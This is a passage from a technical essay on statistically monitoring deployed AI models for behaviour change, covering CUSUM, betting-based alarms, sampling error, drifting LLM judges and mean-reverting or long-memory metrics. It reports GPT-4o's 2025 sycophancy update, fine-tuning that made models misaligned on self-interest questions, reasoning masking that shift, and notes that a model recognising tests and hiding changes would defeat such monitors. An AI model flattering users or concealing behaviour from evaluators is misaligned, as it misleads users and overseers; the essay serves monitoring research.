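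CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, even if nothing ever changes. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) gives this as the reason for limiting the rate of false alarms instead of their probability. With an average run length of 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 30%.

Ordinary significance tests are worse when repeated daily. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a page of documentation for monitoring software, explains that if each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one after $t$ tests is $1 - 0.95^t$, which is 51% after 14 days and 95% after 60. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one per day, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can check every day indefinitely, and the total chance of a false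 alarm is at most 5%.

The guarantee comes from a betting argument. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the level has risen. After each reading, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the likelihood ratio $e^{\ell(x_n)}$. If nothing has changed, this factor has a mean of 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality limits how lucky the gambler can be in a fair game:

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

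An alarm that rings when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever ringing falsely. The formula for drift away from a threshold gives the same answer. While nothing has changed, the logarithm of the wealth drifts down by $\theta^2/2$ a day with volatility $\theta$, so its chance of ever reaching $\ln 20$ is $e^{-\ln 20}$, or 5%.

The logarithm of this wealth is CUSUM's running sum without the resets, and without them the alarm can be much slower. If the 1-point shift comes on the first day, the alarm takes 24 days on average. But before the shift, the log-wealth falls each day by as much, on average, as it rises each day afterward. If the shift comes after a year, the gambler needs another year to recover the losses, so the average delay is about 389 days.

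GLIDE's monitor does not require the operator to know the size of the shift or the distribution of the errors, only that each score lies between 0 and 1. For a given boldness $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the wealth is

$$W_t(\beta) = \exp\left(\beta S_t - \psi(\beta)V_t\right), \qquad \psi(\beta) = -\log(1-\beta) - \beta.$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of the differences between each batch of readings and a forecast made before it, and $V_t$ is the sum of the squares of those differences. Since the best $\beta$ depends on the unknown change, the monitor averages the wealth over all values of $\beta$. It then computes a lower bound for the average level since the start and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the operator's tolerance.

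According to the documentation, a long stable history slows this alarm. If the metric rises from 5% to 6%, it has to stay at 6% for longer than it was at 5% before the average even passes a tolerance of 5.5%. GLIDE suggests averaging over recent batches only.

*E-detectors*, which Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo introduced, solve the problem by starting a new bet of one unit every day. A bet that begins just before the change has no old losses to recover. If $r_t$ is the return on day $t$ and $\lambda_t$ the share of wealth at stake, the total wealth of all bets is

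$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t).$$

While nothing changes, the gambler's expected total cannot exceed the amount paid in, which grows by one unit a day. If the alarm rings when the total reaches 1,000, the gambler must on average have paid in at least 1,000 units by then, so the average run length is at least 1,000 days. The new daily bets restore the speed of detection, but the guarantee again applies to the average run length, and a false alarm will come eventually.

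### A betting monitor on text, images and medical notes

The gambler may change the bet each day, as long as they choose it before seeing that day's reading. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to monitor text and images directly, without a metric fixed in advance. Its monitor trains a classifier to separate recent items from older ones, then bets that the next item will score higher than a calibration set of 30 items from before the change. The guarantee is approximate because 30 items give only an estimate of normal behaviour, but in simulations with a calibration set of this size, the average run length was still above its nominal value.

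They tested the monitor on three kinds of data:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%.
- In notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and then edited by rheumatologists, the change was a real model update in February 2026.

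One version of the monitor uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an item's content. Another uses yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. At the same nominal run length, these adaptive monitors generally raised alarms sooner than monitors with a fixed direction. On the reviews, the question version was the quickest apart from a monitor given the true shift, and it was only slightly slower than that one. On the medical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, the embedding version was quicker, but the questions still helped explain the alarm. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed redundant or unnecessary sections fell from 86% to 54%.

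One of the fixed monitors tested used a direction based on a written description of the true shift. It did poorly on the reviews, so knowing roughly what will change does not guarantee a good metric for it. The experiments are less informative about long quiet periods, because betting began only 20 to 25 items before the change. The artificial shifts were also large, and a 1-point rise in a compliance rate would be much harder to detect.

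### CUSUM on conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and four other detectors within single conversations. In each 100-turn conversation, the model had to track a changing state, such as the stock in several warehouses, and a program computed the correct answer for every turn. Three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each went through 30 conversations. The questions became harder at a scheduled turn in 18 of them and stayed at the same difficulty in the other 12.

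When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within about twenty turns, even at constant difficulty. Accuracy also fell in the conversations meant to define normal behaviour. For accuracy, most detector configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

Şenol therefore also ran the conversations with a correct summary of the state instead of the history. This prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. He developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models, Llama and Gemma. CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changing conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma within the allowed 33 turns.

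The detector failed partly because its warm-up was long. It averaged accuracy over the last 20 turns and ignored the first 20 of these averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In two of the three changing scenarios, the first change came at turn 34. Neighbouring averages also shared 19 of their 20 turns, so the averages the detector added up were not independent.

In a later analysis, Şenol applied CUSUM to the individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. It detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But with Llama it also raised an alarm in 3 of the 12 conversations without a change, a rate of 25% against a target of 5%, because the threshold set on GPT-4o-mini did not work for Llama.

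Judging by the CUSUM formulas, a shorter warm-up and a fixed baseline could not have solved the problem on their own. At 80% accuracy, a single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of 40 points, so a 20-point drop is half a standard deviation, the same ratio as in the compliance example. Limiting the chance of a false alarm within 100 turns to 5% requires an average run length of roughly 2,000 turns. The mean delay is then about 36 turns, but the test allowed only 33.

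Pooling conversations helps because it reduces the noise. With six conversations per turn, the same formula gives a delay of about 8 turns. When Şenol pooled six conversations, CUSUM detected the change in all three scenarios for both models. It gave a false alarm in neither of the two unchanged groups for Llama and in one of the two for Gemma. Two groups are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because even with no false alarms in either, the true rate could be as high as 78%.

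All of these detectors used accuracy, which an operator cannot compute without the correct answers. The substitute metrics that don't require correct answers did worse. With GPT-4o-mini and the full history, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in that similarity would have stayed near zero throughout.

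## Readings, sampling error and the judge

An operator never sees the level of a metric, only readings of it. Write $L_t$ for the level on day $t$ and $R_t$ for the reading. Then

$$R_t = L_t + e_t,$$

where the error $e_t$ has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For now, suppose that the errors on different days are independent.

### Why sampling error does not accumulate

If Monday's reading is 3 points too high by chance, Tuesday's error is still as likely to be negative as positive. A movement of the level, by contrast, stays in every later reading until another movement reverses it. The difference between two readings $k$ days apart shows the contrast. For a level that wanders with volatility $\sigma$, its variance is

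$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{t+k}-R_t) = \sigma^2 k + 2s^2.$$

Only the first term grows with the gap between readings. If the level is constant, two readings a year apart differ by no more, on average, than two readings a day apart.

Sampling error therefore sets off alarms differently from Brownian motion. When the level is constant, every reading has the same probability $p$ of being past the threshold, so the mean wait for a false alarm is $1/p$ readings, and very long waits are exponentially rare. When the level wanders without drift, adding such errors makes early alarms more common, but the mean wait stays infinite because some paths wander so far from the threshold that no plausible error could push a reading past it.

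### Fifty runs a day

Suppose a model solves 56% of a large pool of programming tasks, and an operator draws 50 of them at random each day. The standard error of a daily reading is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.44}{50}} = 7.0 \text{ points},$$

so 95% of readings fall within about 13.8 points of the true rate. An alarm at 53%, 3 points below the baseline, then rings on about a third of all days although nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is 94%. To get only one false alarm in 1,000 days, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 34%.

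With 1,400 runs, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% band is about ±2.6 points. The operator can do 1,400 runs in one day or collect 50 a day for four weeks. If they check only the average of each four-week block, the alarm at 53% goes off falsely in about 1.2% of blocks, or about once every six and a half years.

Averaging over a block delays detection. If the success rate falls by 6 points on the first day of a block, the alarm will almost certainly go off, but only four weeks later. A fall of 3 points puts the block average at the threshold, so each block has an even chance of an alarm and the mean delay is eight weeks.

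A rolling average over the last 28 days reacts sooner, and after a 6-point fall it should reach 53% in about two weeks. But it also looks like a random walk, because neighbouring averages share 27 of their 28 days. For two averages $k$ days apart, with $k$ up to 28, the difference has variance $2ks^2/28^2$. This grows in proportion to $k$, as it would for a driftless level with a volatility of 0.35 points per square root of a day. The growth stops at 28 days, but a month of the chart would show slow, smooth movement even if the model had not changed.

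Comparing two dates takes more runs than comparing one date with a known baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers on each date. Telling 56% from 53% takes about 4,300 answers, and telling a compliance rate of 5% from one of 8% takes about 1,050. For the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% that Kaplan asks about, he puts the number at about 4,000.

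### Measuring an unchanged model

These formulas assume independent answers, and a real test may have other sources of error. One way to check for them is to measure something that has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) studies whether shortcuts that make models cheaper to run also make their output worse. It includes a condition provably identical in distribution to the unmodified model, so any difference measured between the two would reveal a flaw in the experiment.

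In his later study of behaviour changes, Kaplan put every question to each model version twice and compared the two sets of answers. On the questions about declining unneeded resources, which he groups under self-interest, the two sets differed by about 3 percentage points in a typical case and by 0.6 points on average over 40 versions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as many as expected by chance. Dividing the typical difference by $\sqrt2$ gives the error of a single set of answers, here about 2 points. An operator can estimate this error in the same way before setting a threshold.

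The 30 self-interest questions had six wordings each, which gave 180 prompts. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to 180 unrelated questions. Kaplan therefore treated each question as a cluster and calculated his intervals by resampling whole questions. In the worst case, the correlation tripled the variance of a comparison, so 180 answers gave only about as much information as 60 independent ones. An operator who ignored the correlation in that case would make the distance from the baseline to the threshold too small by a factor of $\sqrt3$.

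The smallest shift that such a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning on, this was about 3 points on self-interest, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. With reasoning off it was 6.5 to 8 points, and for Llama 3.1 8B, a model without a reasoning phase, 8 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so a test of that size would usually miss a rise in compliance from 5% to 8%.

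More questions would improve these figures, but a better judge would help little. When Kaplan had the judge rescore 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variance in his comparisons.

Asking more questions does not reduce an error that all answers share. Readings of the same unmodified model on different server instances differed by up to about 3 points. In one such comparison, the difference fell from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan left out answers that took no position. If the shared error has standard deviation $v$ and a single answer has standard deviation $s_1$, the standard error of a reading from $n$ independent answers is $\sqrt{s_1^2/n+v^2}$, which never falls below $v$ however large $n$ is.

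### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan's fine-tuning on partly harmful medical advice, mentioned earlier, shows how the readings respond to a real change. He trained both Qwen and Llama this way, on 6,000 questions each time. The comparison model was trained on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. The table gives the fall in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

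| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

The medical advice followed the same pattern. The Qwen model trained at 75% gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

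A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens (word fragments) of it, though this limit usually cut the reasoning short. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, may also have hidden part of the shift, but less than real reasoning did. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then gave an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies. He suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, since the training examples contained none, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training.

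The reasoning setting is therefore part of the metric an alarm monitors. If an operator tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money, behaviour can change by 30 points overnight without any change to the weights. Anthropic, for example, lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool in March 2026 and reversed the decision a month later, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

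Harmless training also shifted some metrics. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned in advance, but both drops are many times larger than the 3-point gap between baseline and threshold in the running example.

### One score for everything

In a preliminary run with seven behavioural dimensions and Qwen's reasoning on, fully harmful training lowered the share of aligned answers on self-interest by about 18 points. The share across all seven dimensions fell by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. An alarm on the overall score would probably not have gone off.

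Much of the loss comes from averaging. If one of seven equally weighted and equally noisy dimensions shifts, the average shifts by a seventh as much, but its noise shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt7$, so the signal is 2.6 times weaker relative to the noise. A separate alarm on each dimension avoids this, but each alarm needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same. For a 5% chance of a false alarm per round of testing, the threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.45 standard errors, a factor of 1.5. Separate alarms are therefore better than the overall score at catching a shift in one dimension, but worse at catching a small shift in all seven.

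### When the judge changes

A judge that makes mistakes is tolerable if its mistakes stay the same. Suppose it misses a share $m$ of the answers that comply with harmful requests and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the refusals. Ignoring sampling error, the reading is

$$R = (1-m)L + f(1-L).$$

Kaplan argues that constant biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. Under the formula, the constant offset $f$ does cancel, but the measured shift is still $(1-m-f)$ times the true one. His judge of medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers and flagged no correct ones. With a compliance judge like that, an alarm set at a reading of 8% would go off only when the true level reached 10.4%.

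If $m$ or $f$ changes, the reading moves even if the model stays the same. For example, if the level is 5% and an update causes a previously error-free judge to flag 3.2% of refusals, the reading rises to 8% and the alarm rings. At this level there are 19 refusals for every compliant answer, so a slight change in how the judge treats refusals can move the reading a lot. A change in the judge can also hide a real change in the model. If the level rises to 8% while the judge starts to miss 37.5% of compliant answers, the reading stays at 5%. Unlike sampling error, a change in the judge persists from one reading to the next, and a series of updates can add up to the wandering judge described earlier.

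Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, discuss this risk for a monitoring system that the US retailer Target has run for over six months. Every four hours an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, scores product recommendations from 1 to 10, and low scores trigger alerts. The company behind a judge may change it without notice. The paper has no recorded case of that, but it reports how a revised prompt changed scores on a fixed set of about 420 human-labelled recommendations. The revision was meant to make the judge's output easier to process and to reduce alerts. The share of recommendations flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, which on a dashboard would have looked like an improvement in the products. But for substitute products, the share of bad recommendations that the judge caught fell from 63% to 32%.

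The same prompt hurt performance far more with other judges. Performance here is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen bad recommendation below a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC fell from 0.871 to 0.829 for o3, from 0.856 to 0.668 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.836 to 0.528 for GPT-5.

Target's system issues a warning if a run's share of low scores is 15 points above the average of the past 7 days, or if that average is 10 points above the average of the past 30 days. Neither check distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the products. Both use moving baselines, which follow slow trends. The 7-day window is centred about 11.5 days later than the 30-day window, so a steady rise of less than about 0.87 points a day would never trigger the second check, although it could raise the share by as much as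 26 points in a month. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured detection delays or false-alarm rates.

A newer version of a judge can be either stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on a test set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could restore the old scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, so an alarm on its scores would barely respond to a change in quality.

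### Fixed answers with human labels

Since a reading mixes the model's behaviour with the judge's, the operator needs a second measurement that only the judge can affect. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The judge rescores them at regular intervals, and a betting alarm like those in the previous section monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The answers never change, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

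Li tested this on simulated streams built from real answers and real changes in the judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered most of them by 0.04 to 0.23, enough to set off the alarm on the monitored system even though that system had not changed. To detect such changes, the judge rescored one of 200 fixed answers after every five new items. With the stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams, and in all 120 on a second dataset.

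The method needs enough data to work. In another test with only 50 fixed answers and one check per 20 items, the main alarm usually went off long before the check on the judge, and the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed. It was also slow to detect the more lenient Gemini version, with a median delay of about 500 items even at the higher rate of checking. Li also tried repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window at every observation, and this gave false alarms in 75% of streams without any change.

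Having the judge score a fixed set of answers cannot show whether an unchanged judge no longer suits the material. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a judge can come to agree less with people because users start asking about different things. Checking for this requires fresh human labels. In the production system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people label about 300 new items a week, with extra weight on recent products. This check also has sampling error. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of items, a simple random sample of 300 estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

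### Metrics that do not respond

All these remedies assume that the metric moves when the behaviour of interest changes. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that tests before release generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Stricter thresholds on the existing metrics would have produced more false alarms without detecting the problem, and user approval even improved.

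Bajaj distinguishes failures that an operator could detect by adding an available measurement from those that no available signal reveals. Sycophancy was detectable in this way, and OpenAI later added tests for it. Adding tests also worked at Anthropic in 2026. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from a new instruction to keep answers short, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction.

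A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is harder to monitor. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed shifts at least as large as the others, so recognition probably did not distort his results. But he did not study models that hide a change on purpose. If such a model could recognise the questions, neither more questions nor a better judge would help.

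## Metrics that revert, repeat or cannot fall below zero

Premise 1 of the argument for late alarms is that the level moves like Brownian motion, in which a shock stays in the level until other shocks cancel it. If the effect of a shock fades instead, the level tends to return to a usual value, and the mean wait for an alarm is finite. Many charts look like Brownian motion because each day's value is close to the last and the line wanders for weeks, but correlation between neighbouring days is not enough to establish the premise.

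### Shocks that fade

The simplest model of fading shocks is the first-order *autoregressive* model, or AR(1):

$$L_{n+1} - m = \rho\,(L_n - m) + \varepsilon_n.$$

Here $m$ is the usual value, $\varepsilon_n$ is a new independent shock, and $\rho$ is the share of the gap from $m$ that remains the next day. The days are independent if $\rho = 0$, and the level is a random walk if $\rho = 1$. With $\rho = 0.87$, neighbouring days are strongly correlated, but only 37% of a shock is left after a week and about 1% after a month.

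The continuous version is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*,

$$dL_t = -\kappa\,(L_t - m)\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion with a volatility of 1 and $\kappa$ is the rate of return. The return time $1/\kappa$ is the time in which a gap shrinks to 37% of its size, so $\rho = 0.87$ corresponds to seven days. The spread of the level grows at first as it does in Brownian motion, but it settles at a long-run standard deviation of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{2\kappa}$.

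Nobody has found a simple formula for the full distribution of the wait. Martin, Kearney and Craster (2018), in *Long- and short-time asymptotics of the first-passage time*, show that one published formula is wrong unless the threshold lies exactly at the usual value. The mean does have an exact expression. For a level that starts at its usual value, with $\varphi$ the normal density,

$$E[T] = \frac1\kappa\int_0^{a/s}\frac{\Phi(z)}{\varphi(z)}\,dz \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\kappa}\,\frac{s}{a}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

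The approximation holds for a distant threshold. Its inverse is the alarm rate, which equals the pull at the threshold, $\kappa a$, times the long-run probability density of the level there.

Suppose the compliance rate has a usual value of 5%, a long-run standard deviation of 1 point and a return time of seven days. Its volatility is then 0.53, close to the 0.5 in the running example.

| Distance to the threshold | Approximate formula | Exact mean wait |
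|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 65 days | 73 days |
| 3 points | 526 days | 609 days |
| 4 points | 36 years | 39 years |

The mean wait is finite, but it grows exponentially with the square of the distance to the threshold. At 3 points, the median wait is about 420 days. A driftless level with the same volatility would have an infinite mean wait but a median of 69 days. Mean reversion therefore makes very long waits rarer but the typical wait much longer. After one year, about 55% of alarms on the reverting level have not fired, compared with 23% on the driftless one. After ten years, the figures are about 0.2% and 7%.

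For a distant threshold, the wait is close to exponentially distributed. Martin and colleagues explain that over long periods the starting level stops mattering, so each new period has a roughly equal chance of an alarm. The average run length is then a sensible measure of false alarms again. However, crossings cluster, because a level that has just crossed 8% is still near it. Lestang, Ragone and colleagues (2017), in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*, simulated an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process for a million return times, with a threshold 3.5 standard deviations from the centre. Most gaps between crossings lasted about one return time or less. After they discarded those gaps, the rest followed the exponential law. An operator whose metric has a seven-day return time should likewise count several alarms within a week as one event.

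On such a metric, a fixed threshold can also detect a lasting change with a finite mean delay. If an update moves the usual value from 5% to 6%, the metric settles around a level only 2 percentage points below the threshold, and the mean wait for an alarm falls from 609 days to about 79. If the usual value moves to 7%, the mean wait is about 25 days.

These numbers depend heavily on how the pull changes with distance from the usual value. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process it grows with distance, like a spring. Martin and colleagues also treat a pull of constant strength, which they call dry friction. With the same volatility and long-run standard deviation, constant pull gives a mean wait of 465 days at 3 points, not far from the 609 days for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. At 4 points it gives about 5.4 years instead of 39. An operator who has rarely seen the level more than 2 points from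 normal has little evidence about which pull applies further out.

The return time matters in a less obvious way. The next table keeps the volatility at exactly 0.5 and the distance at 3 points:

| Return time | Long-run standard deviation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9 points | 1,066 days |
| 30 days | 1.9 points | 150 days |
| 1 year | 6.8 points | 247 days |
| 10 years | 21 points | 681 days |
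| No return | unlimited | infinite |

A fast return keeps the level so close to 5% that it rarely gets near 8%. A slow return lets it wander far below the start, as Brownian motion does. Mean waits are shortest at intermediate return speeds. The wait is also sensitive to volatility. In the first row, reducing volatility from 0.53 to 0.5 raises the mean wait from 609 days to 1,066. The last rows are unrealistic for a compliance rate, because a level with a standard deviation of 21 points around 5% would spend much of its time below zero.

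### A floor at zero

Suppose the level has no drift and no usual value, but bounces off 0%. The mean remaining wait $f(x)$ from a level of $x$ then obeys the same equation as for CUSUM, with zero drift and the alarm at 8:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}f''(x) = -1,\qquad f'(0) = 0,\qquad f(8) = 0.$$

*Rare Events and Single Big Jump Effects in Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025) solves the reverting case with the same two kinds of boundary. Here the solution is

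$$f(x) = \frac{8^2 - x^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and a start at 5% gives a mean wait of $(64-25)/0.25 = 156$ days.

The floor reduces the mean delay from infinity to 156 days, but the median only falls from 79 days to 78, because half of the alarms ring before the floor has much effect. The floor mainly shortens the long delays. With it, 12% of alarms are still silent after one year, compared with 25% without it. After ten years, fewer than one in ten million are still silent, compared with 7.9% without it.

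A limit shortens the mean wait less when it lies far from the start. The programming metric of the previous section starts at 56%, with an alarm at 53%, and can rise as far as 100%. With the same volatility, its mean wait is $(47^2-44^2)/0.25$, or about three years.

The mean wait of 156 days assumes that the rate bounces off 0% and that it moves by as many points near zero as it does at 5%. If a model that reaches 0% instead stays there, because it has come to refuse everything, the rate reaches 8% before 0% with probability 5/8. The alarm then never sounds in three cases out of eight, so the mean wait is again infinite. The movements may also shrink as the rate falls, so that a model at 1% moves by a tenth of a point in the time that a model at 5% moves by half a point. If the logarithm of the rate wanders without drift, it has no floor, and the rate can keep approaching zero without reaching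 it. With a volatility of 10% of the current rate per square root of a day, the median wait is 49 days and the mean is infinite.

### Long memory

In the models so far, the shocks are independent. In *fractional Brownian motion* they are correlated over all time spans. The spread of the level grows as $t^H$, where the Hurst index $H$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1/2 for ordinary Brownian motion. When $H$ is above 1/2, a rise makes further rises more likely, and when $H$ is below 1/2, it makes a fall more likely.

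George Molchan found in 1999 that the chance of silence falls roughly as

$$P(T > t) \sim t^{-(1-H)}.$$

*Universality for persistence exponents of local times of self-similar processes* (2018) calls $1-H$ the persistence exponent. A short argument makes this value plausible. With the threshold at the starting level and one check a day, the mean of the highest rise above the start over $n$ days grows as $n^H$, like the spread. Adding one day to the front of the record raises this mean only through cases in which the new first day lies above all later ones. These are exactly the cases in which an alarm set at that day's level stays silent. The chance of silence is therefore proportional to the growth of $n^H$ per day, which is proportional to $n^{H-1}$, as long as the average size of the extra rise in those cases approaches a constant.

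Proving a precise law took much longer. According to Mönch (2026), in *Local structure at the maximum and sharp persistence asymptotics*, the known bounds on the probability of no alarm by time $t$ differed from the power law $t^{-(1-H)}$ by powers of $\log t$ when $H$ was below 1/2. Mönch removed these factors and proved that the probability times $t^{1-H}$ tends to a positive constant. For $H$ above 1/2, the known upper bound is a constant times $t^{-(1-H)}$, and the lower bound is smaller by a power of $\log t$.

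These bounds imply that the mean wait is infinite for every $H$, because the mean is the area under the curve of the chance that the alarm has not yet fired, and that chance falls more slowly than $1/t$. When the elapsed time grows tenfold, the chance falls by a factor of about 6.3 for $H = 0.2$, 3.2 for $H = 0.5$ and 1.6 for $H = 0.8$. A metric with a small $H$ has no usual level and its spread still grows without limit, though it may look mean-reverting on a chart because rises tend to be followed by falls.

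An operator who does not know $H$ should expect most long waits to come from the largest possible values of $H$. *Persistence Probability of Fractional Brownian Motion with Random Hurst Exponent* (2026) uses this idea to prove a lower bound on the probability that the alarm stays silent when $H$ is random, by considering only values near the maximum. Similarly, when the drift was unknown, the slowest drifts determined the mean delay.

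CUSUM can still be useful when a metric has long memory. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* proves that CUSUM is the best alarm for a steady drift that appears in fractional Brownian motion, for any $H$, if the delay is measured in accumulated information instead of days. This guarantee applies only if the alarm adds up log-likelihood ratios computed for the correlated process, not a plain sum of deviations.

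### Daily and weekly cycles

A metric can also repeat in cycles, since users may ask different things at night than during working hours and the load on a provider's servers varies over the week. The next section describes measurements of GPT-4o that contain such cycles. A purely cyclic metric triggers an alarm within one period if its peak reaches the threshold, and otherwise never triggers one.

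Noise makes the timing less certain. Suppose an operator takes a reading every hour, with independent errors of 1 point, and sets the threshold 3 points above the average level. If the level is constant, a false alarm comes about every 741 hours, or once a month. If the level rises and falls by 1 point over the day, a false alarm comes about every 168 hours, or once a week. At the peak, the level is only 2 points below the threshold, which adds far more false alarms than the trough prevents. About three quarters of all false alarms fall in the six hours around the peak.

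A fixed threshold on a metric whose level cycles is equivalent to a cycling threshold on a metric whose level is constant. *A Lower Bound for the First Passage Time Density* (2011) mentions results for an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a periodically varying boundary. The equivalence suggests comparing each reading with the usual value for that hour and weekday.

Sampling at an unsuitable interval can make a daily cycle look like drift. If the operator tests every 25 hours, each test falls one hour later in the day than the last, so the readings take 25 days to trace out the daily cycle. The metric seems to drift upwards for about half of that time, although its daily average never changes. Testing at the same hour every day avoids this, but leaves the other hours unobserved.

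### Correlated readings and false alarms

Readings become correlated when an operator samples faster than disturbances fade. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that the same disturbance then affects several successive readings. The CUSUM formulas in the earlier section assumed independent errors, and even mild correlation changes their results.

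Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the effect for a stream of items that are each either defective or not. The normal defect rate was 1%. In their model, the chance of a defect depends on whether the previous item was defective. With a correlation of 0.10, a defect follows another defect 10.9% of the time instead of 1%. For an AI model, a comparable dependence could arise if a user who has obtained one harmful answer immediately asks for more. The table gives the mean number of items until a false alarm, for a CUSUM tuned to a rate of 2.5% and for an alarm that rings when a block of 100 items contains at least five defects:

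| Correlation between neighbours | CUSUM | Blocks of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 | 29,135 |
| 0.05 | 18,465 | 16,957 |
| 0.10 | 12,661 | 11,200 |
| 0.25 | 5,488 | 4,683 |
| 0.50 | 2,271 | 1,925 |

A correlation of 0.10 more than doubles the rate of false alarms, and most operators would not notice a correlation that weak on a chart.

The reason is that correlated errors accumulate for a while before they cancel. For an AR(1) error, the variance of a long sum is larger than for independent errors by the factor

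$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

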